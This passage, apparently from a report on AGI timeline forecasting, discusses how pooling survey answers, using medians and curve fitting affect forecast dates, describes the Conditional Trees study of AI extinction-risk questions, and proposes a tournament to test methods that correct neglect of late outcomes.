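Pooling HLMI with the much later FAOL answers moves the 50% date 26 years later. But the 80% date moves seven years earlier, so the pooled forecast gives less probability to the years after 2110 than the HLMI forecast did. The cause is the switch from the mean to the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 60%, but the median is 85% and would stay there even if the two doubters lowered their answers to zero.

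In the real sample, the median probability that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2103 is 80%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 25%. Adamczewski recommends showing this range unless readers need a very short summary. Adamczewski has very high confidence that showing it is an improvement, but only moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence in using the median.

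Pooling the two sets of answers produces a date between them but doesn't correct the effect of wording. The pooled date is right only if the errors in the two sets happen to balance.

Adamczewski also found that the survey's curve fitting can nearly eliminate the probability a respondent leaves for late dates or never. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for later or never. The gamma curve fitted to that respondent's answers left only 0.02%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve explains little of the overall result.

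### Asking what would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a method that uses experts' imaginations to find useful questions about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about what events would greatly change their estimates of that risk, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their estimates of the risk if it did or didn't happen.

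McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is high if the forecaster expects the answer to change their mind a lot. A question about an event that would change the forecaster's mind completely but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

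Applied to AGI dates, a conditional tree could also expose an inconsistent forecast. Suppose a panelist gives a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 and a 10% chance of a lasting ban on large training runs by 2040. With the ban, the panelist would raise the 20% to 60%, and without it, they would leave it at 20%. Their overall probability should then be

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

The panelist left the possibility of a ban out of the original 20%. They can fix the inconsistency by raising the 20%, or by deciding that a ban is less likely or would matter less. The tree therefore exposes the omission but doesn't determine the right number.

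The method is especially likely to miss ways that AGI could arrive late. The interviewers looked for events that participants thought at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. This keeps the list manageable, but AGI could arrive late in a great many ways that are each much less likely, and the tree would leave most of them out. McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much forecasters expected to learn, not whether their forecasts improved, and the estimates are uncertain because there were only eight forecasters.

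### A trial that could give an answer

None of the trials described here scored forecasts of AGI dates, which nobody can score yet. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and such a tournament could include a randomised test of the correction methods. Panelists would forecast when AI will reach each of, say, fifty milestones, with options for each of the next three years and for "later or never". One group would simply answer the questions. A second would first explain one early and one late outcome, a third would first read equally detailed lists of possible causes of delay and routes to success, and a fourth would start from how often AI met similar milestones on time.

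After three years, the researchers could compare the share of milestones that belonged under "later or never" with the probability each group had given that option. If the group asked plain questions gave too low a probability and a group using one of the methods came closer to the actual share, that would be the first direct evidence that the method corrects neglect of late outcomes in AI forecasting. The fifty milestones would have to be of different kinds, or a single surge or slump in AI progress could decide the result for all of them. Even then, the late option would mostly cover delays of a few years, which are far easier to imagine than the sixty-year delay that would put AGI in 2085.
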